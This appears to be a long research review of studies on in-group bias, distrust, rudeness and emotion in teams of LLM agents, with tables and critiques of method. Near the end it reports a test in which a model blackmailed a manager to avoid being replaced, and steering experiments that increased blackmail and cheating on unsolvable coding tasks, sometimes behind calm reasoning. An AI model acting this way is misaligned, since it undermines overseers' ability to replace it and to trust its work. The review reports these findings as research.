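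Lack of skill explains much of the failure. Even without the warning, a quarter of the Qwen3-14B games failed. The smaller Qwen3-8B reached valid consensus in only 15.8% of games across both versions. The success rate, averaged over both models, fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Both models are small and come from the same family, so we don't know whether a warning would affect the much stronger models that now run most serious agent teams.

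It's also unclear how precise the 16-point difference is, because the paper reports the number of games inconsistently. It gives 25 games per configuration in one place and 600 games in total in another, but two models, three group sizes and two prompts make 12 configurations, so 600 games would mean 50 each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 27 points with 50 games per configuration, and about 1.5 to 31 with 25. The warning probably matters in either case, but its effect could be anything from small to very large.

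The comparison prompt is a bigger problem. Berdoz and colleagues describe it as not mentioning Byzantine agents, but the version printed in their appendix tells the agents that there are none, that everyone is honest, and to "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and no version of the prompt left the subject out. The warning may have lowered the success rate, the reassurance may have raised it, or both.

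The two prompts also give different rules for voting. Reassured agents should vote to stop when all agents propose the same number, while warned agents should do so when all *honest* agents appear to propose the same number. Warned agents don't know who is honest, so they might keep voting to continue because they can't tell whether the condition is met. Their instructions are also slightly inconsistent, since one line requires all agents to agree and another requires only the honest ones to. To find out whether distrust caused the delay, we could look at the warned groups that ran out of time. If their members were already proposing the same number, the problem was in the voting, but distrust would be a more likely explanation if they kept refusing to move to each other's numbers.

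Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) did include a neutral version in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, although in a different task. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, showed each model the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers, and measured how often it dropped the answer it had given alone and adopted theirs. The models switched in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no description, 19.6% when a label described them as safety-aligned, and 6.2% when a label described them as not safety-aligned. Reassurance raised the rate by about as much as warning lowered it. If Qwen3-14B reacts similarly, perhaps half of the difference in the number game comes from the reassurance.

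Doubting peers helped models in Soffer and colleagues' test, where the peers were always wrong, but it could only waste time in the number game, where every agent was honest. Whether a real team should get a warning depends on how likely it is to contain a bad actor and on how much the warning helps when it does. Berdoz and colleagues compared the two prompts only in groups where everyone was honest, so they measured the harm a warning does but not its benefit. Some other defences don't require agents to suspect everyone.

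### A group label

In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel reported that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary and meaningless. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated this kind of experiment with 64 agents running OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Each agent played a boarding school pupil, and the researchers randomly assigned it to one of two groups.

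In each trial, an agent divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. It knew which group each of them belonged to but not who they were, and it got no points itself. Column 7 treated the two equally. When one pupil came from each group, lower columns gave more to the agent's own group and less to the other. There were three kinds of table. For each point that its own group gained, the other group lost roughly two points, one point or half a point. The researchers also ran trials in which both pupils came from the same group, to check whether the agents had some other reason to avoid the middle. These are the average columns that the agents chose when both groups consisted of agents:

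| Loss to other group per point gained | One pupil from each group | Both from own group | Both from other group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 |

The agents divided points almost equally between two pupils from the same group, whichever group it was. When the pupils came from different groups, the agents clearly favoured their own group. In the one-for-one table, for instance, column 4 gives 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other, whereas column 7 gives 12 to each. In the two-for-one table, column 5 gives 4 points to one pupil and takes 5 from the other, whereas column 7 leaves both at zero. The agents were therefore willing to lower the total to favour their own group, though they did so less when the other group lost more. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the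 one-for-one table, the choices moved to the opposite end, so the agents were following the labels rather than favouring one side of the page.

The bias also increased during the experiment. After each trial, the agents wrote a reflection and stored it in memory. Wang and colleagues think these notes reinforced the bias. An agent that keeps reading its own reasons for favouring Group A may well continue to favour it.

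This is good evidence that gpt-4o-mini reacts to an arbitrary label in this setting, but weak evidence about distrust, because the agents only divided points between others. They never had to believe a message, rely on someone's work or decide whether to share a fact. An agent can give a stranger fewer points without thinking the stranger is unreliable. The school setting may also have encouraged team spirit, and one agent said it made an extreme choice to support a classmate. The bias disappeared when the researchers told agents that everyone in the other group was human, so it depends a good deal on how the prompt describes that group.

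### Labels and what agents have seen

The agents in that experiment gave away points that they could never have kept. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether this matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In most of the simulations, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions in which Chen varied one condition at a time. The measure of favouritism is

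F = (points to own group's member) − (points to other group's member)

and the effect of a label is F when the agent can see the labels, minus F when it can't, in decisions where it has no record of the earlier rounds.

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a large label effect, with a median of about 6, when they couldn't keep any points. The median fell to about 2 when they could keep some. Chen concludes that the large effects in earlier research come mostly from tasks in which the giver loses nothing.

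Part of this drop, though, comes from having fewer points to divide. An agent that keeps four of its ten points has only six left, so the label effect, F, can't exceed 6. GPT-4.1-mini kept roughly four, and its F fell from 6.2 to about 2.6. If we assume that it treats the two candidates equally when it can't see labels, it went from giving its own group about 8.1 points and the other group 1.9 to giving them about 4.3 and 1.7. The label still affected how it divided the points it gave away, since its own group's share fell only from 81% to 72%.

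This problem doesn't affect the results for the newest models, because they showed no label effect even when giving was free. The table gives figures for seven of the eighteen models. The last two columns show F when Chen replaced the ten rounds with an invented record in which the agent's own group had favoured either itself or the other group. In these tests, agents could keep points, and the labels were hidden when they decided.

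| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, agent can keep points | F after own group favoured itself | F after own group favoured the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.7 | 1.5 | 5.7 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 2.2 | 7.6 | −8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
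| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

The group label mattered much less than what an agent had seen its group do. After a record in which their own group favoured the other group, all eighteen models did the same, and arithmetic can't explain this change of sign. When the record showed everyone dividing points equally, F was close to zero for most models and never above 1.6.

GPT-6 Astra took sides strongly once it had seen others do so, even though it divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies in the live games. Its live games stayed fair because every agent opened with an equal split and then saw only equal splits. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group to some extent, but it mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

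A label also affects how agents treat others who haven't done anything yet. After the live games, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models extended their favouritism to newcomers on the basis of the newcomers' labels. Distrust might spread in the same way. If agents from another company's team have twice sent broken code to the web shop, Agent A might doubt the next agent with that company's name, even if that agent has never made a mistake. This is an extrapolation, because Chen measured gifts of points, not belief. The stronger models should also be better at avoiding such distrust. When one member of their own group had been stingy to them and one outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still gave more to their own group.

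The size of these effects depends on how the prompt is worded. In the live games, rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the influence of past rounds on GPT-4.1-mini. Chen therefore limits the strong claim about live history to nine of the stronger OpenAI models, which showed the effect with every wording.

### Whether a label makes agents disbelieve each other

Agents that favour their own group can leave the other group worse off without any hostility towards it. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated 20 agents for 500 turns with six small open-weight models. On each turn, an agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions, such as complimenting, cooperating, gossiping or criticising. A fixed rule turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which the agents could see.

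When the agents couldn't see each other's group labels, they trusted both groups equally. When they could, they trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model, and the gap was still growing after 500 turns. The labels changed who received friendly actions but didn't make the agents choose gossip or criticism more often, so a count of hostile actions would not have shown the bias. The trust scores call for some caution because they partly reflect Lee's rule for updating trust. For example, when one agent cooperated, the rule raised both agents' trust in each other, which made small differences add up.

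Soffer and colleagues came closer to measuring distrust as defined here, because they tested whether a model accepts what others tell it. In one version, they told each model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled the seven mistaken peers as Blue or Green. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model adopted the peers' wrong answer.

| | No groups | Peers in own group | Peers in other group |
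| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers at once | 13.3 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Model reasons step by step first | 6.7 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

A model that answered immediately was less than a third as likely to follow a wrong answer from peers in the other colour group as it was when there were no groups. This is the simplest kind of distrust, since the model discounts the same message because of a meaningless label. The distrust happened to help here because the peers were wrong.

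A correct answer from an outsider can also make a model more likely to accept its own group's mistake. Soffer and colleagues tested models against a mistaken majority from their own group, and averaged the results over three kinds of group (colours, AI versus human, and model families). The models followed the majority in 16.7% of trials without an extra peer, and in 21.4% when one peer from the other group gave the correct answer.

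Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects. The correct outsider no longer did any harm, and the colour labels shifted the results by only one or two percentage points. Many current agents reason before they act, so the figures for immediate answers probably overstate the problem for them. Those figures are more relevant to the cheap, fast models that companies use for routine steps.

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested how agents respond to correct answers from outsiders, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The researchers gave each agent a persona (a short description of an invented person) and showed it two peers who disagreed, one with a similar persona and one with a very different persona. Agents' accuracy improved much more when the similar peer was right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar peer. The bias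 almost disappeared when the researchers removed the personas and left the answers unchanged.

A persona, however, is a less arbitrary cue than a colour, because it can include a person's occupation and interests, which sometimes indicate what that person knows. An agent playing a nurse has some reason to listen to another nurse about a medical question. Part of what Lei and colleagues found could be a crude judgement of expertise, although that wouldn't explain why an agent would favour personas like its own on every subject.

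Disagreement alone can lower trust. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) asked a language model how likely a speaker's judgement was to be sound, before and after the speaker agreed or disagreed with the model's own opinion. In 86% of 712 measurements, trust moved as they had predicted, rising after agreement and falling after disagreement. This reaction can be reasonable, because someone who contradicts a well-founded opinion is more likely to be wrong. But it also means that even polite disagreement about a task can turn into distrust.

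Caticha and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 much simpler learning agents that follow a similar rule. Let h be how strongly a listener agrees with a message, with negative values for disagreement. A biased listener acts as though this value were

h + b, if the speaker has the same label  
h − b, if the speaker has a different label

where b is the strength of the bias. If b is 0.5, a message that the listener mildly agrees with (h = 0.3) counts as disagreement when it comes from the other group (0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2), and trust in the speaker falls. Depending on b and on how many agents were biased, the population could split into two camps that had nothing to do with the labels, or into camps that matched them. When b was very large, agents distrusted the other group even where their opinions agreed. Caticha and colleagues assumed this effect of labels in their simulation and did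 not measure it in language models.

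## Hostile language between agents and its effect on results

Agents seldom insult each other unless someone tells them to. *MoltNet* (2026) compared posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with people's posts on Reddit and found less antagonism on Moltbook. Researchers who study hostility between agents therefore usually instruct them to be hostile.

### Rude debates last longer

Mangold (2025), in *The High Cost of Incivility*, had pairs of agents debate questions such as whether to ban beauty contests or expand NATO. One agent argued for the proposition and the other against it, each trying to convince the other. On its turn, an agent saw the debate so far and either made a new argument or wrote "convinced". A separate moderator agent regularly checked whether the two agreed, because a debater might change its mind without using the word. In some debates both agents were polite.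 In the rest, one agent, chosen at random, was also instructed to be rude.

The rudeness came in three levels. A mildly rude agent was sarcastic and smug, a moderately rude one dismissed the other's arguments as idiotic, and a heavily rude one used insults and showed contempt. With Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, polite debates took 9.4 arguments on average, mildly rude ones 11.3 and moderately rude ones about 11.8. At the heavy level, the model refused to continue so often that Mangold excluded those debates.

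In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) repeated the experiment with two more models. The table gives the average number of arguments per debate and the increase over polite debates. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training.

| Model | Polite | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 9.5 | 11.5 (+22%) | 11.8 (+25%) | – |
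| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.7 | 10.9 (+42%) | 12.5 (+63%) | 13.4 (+74%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3 | 15.1 (+83%) | 13.1 (+58%) | 20.1 (+143%) |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase, given about 230 debates per condition for LLaMA and 1,000 for the other models. The heavily rude Mistral debates varied widely in length, though. The standard deviation is about 16 arguments, so some of these debates ran far beyond 20.

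Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models may cope better with rudeness. Their comparison can't show this, because the three models come from different companies and differ in training as well as size. The pattern also doesn't hold at the moderate level of rudeness, where GPT-OSS slowed down slightly more than the much smaller Mistral. A better test would compare models of several sizes from the same family.

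The rude agent also won more often, about 61% of the time with LLaMA, 63% with GPT-OSS and 75% with Mistral. With LLaMA, speaking first helped even more, since the agent that opened the debate won 68% of the time. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold conclude that rudeness makes an agent more persuasive. But an agent told to call its opponent's arguments idiotic may be slower to write "convinced", which alone would make debates longer and let the rude agent win more of them.

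We can check this roughly by counting every loss as a concession and dividing by the length of the debates. In polite LLaMA debates, each side conceded about 5.3 times per hundred arguments (each lost half of the debates, which averaged 9.45 arguments). In rude debates, the polite agent conceded about 5.2 times per hundred arguments and the rude one about 3.4. LLaMA's polite agents were therefore no easier to persuade when their opponents were rude, but the rude agents gave in less. With Mistral, the polite agent's rate fell from about 6.0 in polite debates to 4.6 in rude ones, where the rude agent's rate was 1.6. These figures average over the levels of rudeness, but they are more consistent with rude agents winning because they are stubborn than because they are persuasive.

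Mangold treats the extra arguments as waste, like a half-hour meeting that runs to 36 minutes because one participant is toxic. He observed that polite agents spent turns restating their points and calming things down. That does sound wasteful, but the debates had no right answer, so we can't tell whether the extra arguments led to better or worse conclusions. A short debate can also reach a bad conclusion. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that overly agreeable agents tend to settle on an answer before they reach the correct one, and can be less accurate than a single agent working alone. To find out whether hostility does damage, we need tasks with results we can score.

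### Teams of disagreeable agents

Keluskar and colleagues used three such tasks. They varied the agents' agreeableness, a personality trait that ranges from cold and antagonistic to warm and cooperative, by adding a line to the start of every agent's instructions. The low-agreeableness line described the agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful, very cold, very harsh, very unsympathetic".

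Besides making an agent rude, this line explicitly instructs it to be distrustful, selfish and uncooperative, so any of these could cause a drop in the results. The experiment is therefore relevant to distrust in working teams, but it doesn't isolate the effect of either distrust or hostile language.

The tasks came from MultiAgentBench, a standard set of tasks for agent teams. In the coding task, three agents wrote a small game in a shared file, with up to five rounds of planning, discussion and programming. In the research task, five agents discussed a topic and came up with a research idea. In the bargaining task, a buyer and a seller haggled over a consumer product. For coding and research, a language model counted how many milestones (steps towards the goal) the team had reached. Bargaining was scored by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

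Keluskar and colleagues also measured how the agents talked. They had a language model split each message into parts and label each part as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion, an acknowledgment or some combination of these. For example, "Cents won't work here. Let's store dollars" contains a disagreement and a suggestion. A second model from another company gave the same labels 88 to 94% of the time. If Q, D, S and A are the total numbers of questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments, then

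φ = (Q + D + S) / (Q + D + S + A)

is the share of acts that explore or challenge instead of accepting what someone else has contributed.

Without a personality instruction, every 100 acts in GPT-4o's coding teams included about 15 questions, no disagreements, 29 suggestions and 56 acknowledgments, so φ was (15 + 0 + 29)/100 = 0.44. With the disagreeable instruction, there were about 10 questions, 45 disagreements, 39 suggestions and 7 acknowledgments (101 in total because of rounding), so φ rose to 94/101 = 0.93. φ also rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for Grok-3, from 0.77 to 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.68 to 0.95 for DeepSeek V3.1.

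A team can have a high φ without being hostile. Agents that ask each other many polite questions and never write "good idea" would also score highly. DeepSeek's disagreeable teams reached 0.95 mostly through suggestions, which made up 77% of their acts. The other three models disagreed much more. To tell these styles apart, Keluskar and colleagues also calculated D/(Q + D + S), the share of exploring acts that are disagreements. It was about 0.11 for DeepSeek and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

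### Harsh words and lost milestones

They counted hostile language in the coding messages separately. The table shows those counts beside the results. In each cell, the first figure is for teams without a personality instruction and the second is for disagreeable teams.

| Model | Hostile share of coding messages | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Negotiations with a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
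| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.6% → 43.1% | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| Grok-3 | 0% → 34.5% | 14.2 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.0% → 10.2% | 12.1 → 8.8 | 9.8 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% → 0% | 11.1 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |

The milestone figures come from the paper's comparison of loaded and neutral wording, and the deal figures come from its table of acceptance rates. The paper's summary of all three tasks gives some different baselines, including 10.7 milestones for DeepSeek in coding and a 40% deal rate for Claude. The paper doesn't explain the differences.

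The teams that used the most hostile language did not lose the most performance. Claude's agents were the most abusive, and one called a teammate an "incompetent fool", yet their coding and research scores didn't fall. GPT-4o's agents used no hostile language, but their research teams lost two thirds of their milestones. One GPT-4o agent expressed distrust without insult, writing of a teammate's code, "I doubt it meets the standards required for this project."

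This comparison covers only four models, and the hostility count comes from the coding task, so GPT-4o's research teams may have been ruder than its coding teams. The count may also include harmless remarks, because 11.6% of Claude's messages counted as hostile even when nobody had told the agents to be disagreeable.

### Does code protect a team?

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each team had to produce. A program has to follow the rules of its programming language and meet a specification, and these constraints keep the team on track even when its agents quarrel. A research idea has no such constraints, so a bad discussion leads directly to a bad idea. Bargaining depends on the agents' willingness to compromise, which the personality instruction directly affects.

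Two of their results don't fit this explanation. Grok-3's coding teams lost about a quarter of their milestones, a statistically significant drop, even though their programs had to follow the same rules as the other teams' programs. Claude's research teams had no such rules in their task and lost nothing. Keluskar and colleagues accept that the effects depend partly on the model.

The evidence that coding was "mostly unchanged" is also weaker than it sounds. Three of the four models scored lower on coding when their agents were disagreeable. Averaged over all four models, coding scores fell by about 16% and research scores by about 33%. The research comparison used 30 runs per condition, while the coding comparison probably used only about ten, judging by the width of its confidence intervals.

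Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. For GPT-4o, d was 1.41 for the collapse in research and 0.51 for the drop in coding. The 95% confidence interval for coding runs from −0.35 to 1.46, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a drop with as large a d as the one in research.

The same coding task can't show that hostility leaves coding unharmed, because even large score changes under other personality instructions could have been due to chance. When DeepSeek's agents were instructed to be low in openness (conventional and incurious), their score fell from 10.7 to 5.7. When Claude's agents were instructed to be highly agreeable, their score rose from 12.1 to 17.5. Keluskar and colleagues found neither change statistically significant.

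The scoring is also a problem. The explanation depends on code having to work, but the reported scores came from a language model that judged the code. It rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and the average without a personality instruction was between 1.0 and 1.7, depending on the model. Scores could hardly have fallen further, so the finding that they didn't fall means very little.

I think another explanation worth testing is that agents in the coding task could open the shared file and see what their teammates had done. If agent A in the web shop sends B nothing but insults, B can still read the new field name in the code. Members of a research team depend much more on discussion. The research teams also had five agents instead of three, which gives a quarrel more chances to disrupt the work. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a research team a shared structured document,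 or by making programming agents describe their code to each other without letting them see each other's code.

### Bargaining

Disagreeable agents almost never made a deal. In the flat-refusal control, Keluskar and colleagues ordered other agents to keep proposing prices and never accept one. The table shows how often each group moved away from its opening offer:

| Model | No instruction | Disagreeable | Ordered never to accept |
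| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |

GPT-4o's disagreeable agents haggled almost normally but declined to close the deal. DeepSeek's and Grok-3's disagreeable agents budged less often than agents ordered to refuse. Claude's disagreeable agents budged in 36% of negotiations, while those ordered to refuse never did because they ended the talks immediately. So flat refusal can't explain the disagreeable agents' behavior. It's unclear which adjective stopped the deals, since a "very selfish" agent has a reason to hold out even if it trusts the other side completely.

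*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) found a similar collapse when buyers were angry. Buyer and seller agents negotiated the prices of 350 real products, with five models and six emotional states. Neutral buyers made a deal 15.3% of the time, happy buyers 28.9% and angry buyers 0.39%. The rates are low partly because half of the negotiations gave the buyer a limit below the seller's cost, so no deal could satisfy both sides, but angry buyers also missed nearly every possible deal.

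The full instruction for anger also told agents to be firm and resist discounts, which may have caused some of the refusals. But the result was almost the same when the prompt contained only the name of the emotion. Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but the angry buyers still turned them down.

Angry negotiations lasted about 6 turns, compared with 11 for neutral ones, whereas rude debates were longer than polite ones. The likely reason is that a buyer can walk away from a negotiation, while the main way to end one of Mangold's debates was for somebody to give in. The length of a conversation is therefore a poor measure of the harm hostility does unless we also know how the conversation can end.

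Agents that make more deals can get worse prices. In the experiment by Keluskar and colleagues, highly agreeable agents raised the deal rate from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude, but the deal rate doesn't measure price. In the experiment by Luca and colleagues, happy buyers made about eight times as many deals as fearful buyers, but their average discount was 10%, compared with 17% for fearful buyers. A user who sends an agent to buy something may therefore prefer one that is less easily satisfied.

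### The same trait in milder words

To separate the trait from the negative tone of words like "unkind" and "harsh", Keluskar and colleagues also tested a neutral version: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy." Each cell in the table gives two results as percentages of the result without a personality instruction, first for the loaded words and then for the neutral ones.

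| Model | Coding | Research | Deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 96 | 34 / 85 | 3 / 43 |
| Grok-3 | 77 / 84 | 70 / 73 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73 / 68 | 60 / 63 | 0 / 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 103 / 83 | 103 / 122 | 0 / 32 |

With neutral wording, GPT-4o's team kept 85% of its research milestones instead of 34%. Wording made little difference for Grok-3 and DeepSeek. In bargaining, neutral wording saved some deals, but every model still lost more than half of its deals.

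The two versions differ in content as well as tone. The neutral one leaves out selfishness and distrust, and an independent-minded colleague needn't be uncooperative. GPT-4o's research teams may have recovered because the wording was milder or because the neutral instruction asked for different behaviour. The later work *Not Birds of a Feather* deals with the tone problem by describing one strength and one drawback of each personality in neutral language.

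The neutral version also casts doubt on the idea that personality harms results by changing φ. Grok-3's φ was 0.44 both with the neutral instruction and with none, yet with the neutral instruction its coding score was 16% lower and its research score 27% lower. Some of this drop may be noise, particularly in coding. If it is real, something changed in these teams that can't be detected by counting questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments. For example, the agents might have put less effort into their own work, which a single-agent version of the experiment could test.

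### One disagreeable agent

A real team is more likely to have one difficult member than a full set. Keluskar and colleagues had hoped that a lone critic might help by stopping the others from agreeing too soon, and ran a pilot in which one disagreeable agent joined an otherwise ordinary team as its first, second or third member. These are the milestones reached:

| Model and task | No disagreeable agents | All disagreeable | First only | Second only | Third only |
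| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.5 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.2 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.0 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek, coding | 12.1 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek, research | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that a team with a critic in the first position can match or slightly exceed the ordinary team, but none of their teams exceeded it. All 18 teams with one disagreeable agent scored below the team with none, including all six with the critic first. Of those six, GPT-4o's came close in both tasks, while the others scored 13% to 37% lower.

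In five cases, one disagreeable agent did more damage than a whole team of disagreeable agents. The worst cases were in coding, which was supposed to be protected. A disagreeable second member cut Grok-3's score in half and DeepSeek's by more than half. In these teams, the first agent creates the program, the second revises it and the third optimises it, so a hostile second agent may have rejected or undone a decent first draft. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe what went wrong in those runs.

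A mixed team might suffer more than a uniformly disagreeable one because the polite members keep trying to accommodate the difficult one. This would be consistent with meta-analyses cited by Keluskar and colleagues, in which human teams did worse when their members differed more in agreeableness. The pilot is small and noisy, so the exact numbers may not replicate, but it doesn't support the idea that adding one hostile agent improves a team. If a team needs a critic, it would make more sense to ask an agent to check for particular errors than to tell it to be selfish and cold.

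### Emotions in software teams

*Agents with Feelings?* (Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed, 2026) reports a larger experiment on programming teams, with a better measure of success. Each team had a planner, an agent that wrote the program and a reviewer that could ask for up to three revisions. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test, including tests the agents never saw. The researchers gave each team one of six emotional states and one of nine personality profiles, and tested all 54 combinations on 282 problems with four models.

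Compared with happy teams, angry teams had 0.79 times the odds of solving a problem, and fearful teams had 0.84 times the odds. If a happy team solved 30% of its problems, an angry one would solve about 25%. This effect is much smaller than the collapse in bargaining, but it occurred even though the code had to pass tests, so tests don't fully protect a team from the effects of its agents' instructions.

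Negative language explained almost none of the difference between good and bad teams. Ding and colleagues measured the share of negative messages with a program designed for code-review comments, then compared the best and worst combinations for each model. In coding, the shares differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and the better team was sometimes more negative. In a second task, where teams reviewed other people's code, the largest difference was 5.9 points.

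This null result is weaker than the small numbers make it look. The program finds only about 58% of negative comments, so it could miss a real difference. Luck may also partly explain which teams ranked best and worst. If 54 equally good teams each had a 30% chance of solving each of 282 problems, the luckiest would beat the unluckiest by about 12 percentage points. The gap between Mistral's best and worst teams was 11 points, from 36% of the problems solved down to 25%. Luck mattered less than in this calculation, because all the teams worked on the same problems. Still, if luck decided much of the ranking, we shouldn't expect language to predict it.

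The experiment also didn't make agents angry at each other. The emotion was part of a general description of the agent, so an angry planner might just be impatient and pick the first solution that comes to mind. The researchers didn't vary agreeableness because studies of people haven't consistently linked it to programming ability, but a trait that doesn't affect how well someone programs alone could still affect a team.

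A more useful measure for studying distrust is what Ding and colleagues call over-revision, where the reviewer sends back a program that already passes every test. In effect, the reviewer treats good work as unreliable. This happened in 4.3% of cases with happy teams, 10.8% with angry ones and 13.0% with fearful ones. Fearful teams also used about 19% more text than happy ones. The reviewers couldn't see the hidden tests, so some caution was reasonable, but the extra caution didn't depend on rude language and didn't produce better programs.

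### Emotion-like states inside a model

All of these experiments used written instructions, and an instruction to act angry may mostly change how an agent writes. Another method, called steering, directly changes the model's internal activity while it works. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B. They found patterns of activity that differed between positive and negative emotional prompts, then strengthened or weakened those patterns on a scale from −10 to 10.

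The model acted as a single agent that planned, made decisions and used tools. It did best at −3, a mildly negative state, where its success rate was 16% higher than in the neutral state. More extreme settings in either direction made it less successful. Sun and colleagues suggest that a mildly negative state leads to more careful analysis. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because −3 was the best of several settings. But the result suggests that a mildly negative state doesn't necessarily make an agent perform worse.

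Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed those stories. To get a pattern for each emotion, they took the average activity for that emotion and subtracted the average across all of them. They added some of these patterns to the model's activity to see what changed. They stress that this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

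Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "hostile" pattern while a model read about an activity made the model much less willing to choose that activity. The activity's preference rating fell by 303 Elo points, which means the model would choose it over a previously equal alternative about 15% of the time instead of 50%. If something similar happened when an agent read a teammate's request, the agent might become less willing to help. However, the researchers tested stated preferences, not teamwork.

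The patterns also affected serious misconduct. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which an early version of the model blackmailed a manager in 22% of cases to avoid being replaced. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of anger also led to more blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company the manager's secret, which destroyed its own leverage.

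In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening "desperate" made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. So a model's behavior can change in ways its language doesn't reveal.

These states seem to be short-lived. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect whatever is emotionally relevant at that point in the text, and found no sign of a lasting mood. But an old insult could still affect the model's behaviour for as long as the model has access to that part of the conversation.

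*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that Claude also tracks the current speaker's and the other speaker's emotions separately. Researchers could therefore test agent teams by inserting an insult into a teammate's message and checking whether the agent that reads it only registers the teammate's anger, or whether a hostile pattern also appears as it prepares its own reply. They could then remove that pattern and see whether the agent shares more information or does better work.

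## Information that is not shared or not believed

A team can fail to use a fact in two ways. First, the agent that knows it may never mention it, or may mention it once and drop it when the others disagree. Second, the others may read it but give it too little weight. Distrust could cause either failure, because an agent that suspects its teammates has reason to withhold information from them and to doubt what they report.

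### What a little distrust costs

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the loss from disbelieved reports depends on trust. Suppose the web shop team must choose between two payment services, and the odds are 3 to 1 against option B on the evidence so far. One agent then reports a fact in favour of B. Let t be the probability, in the other agents' view, that this agent is trustworthy. A trustworthy agent sends such a report with probability 0.9 if B is the right choice and 0.1 if B is the wrong one. An untrustworthy agent sends it with probability 0.5 in either case, so its report gives no evidence about which option is right.

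The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if B is right than if B is wrong:

(0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)) / (0.1t + 0.5(1 − t)) = (0.5 + 0.4t) / (0.5 − 0.4t)

To get the new odds for B, the listeners multiply the old odds, 1/3, by this ratio.

| Trust in the sender (t) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that B is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 67% |
| 0.625 | 3 | 50% |
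| 0.4 | 1.9 | 39% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% |

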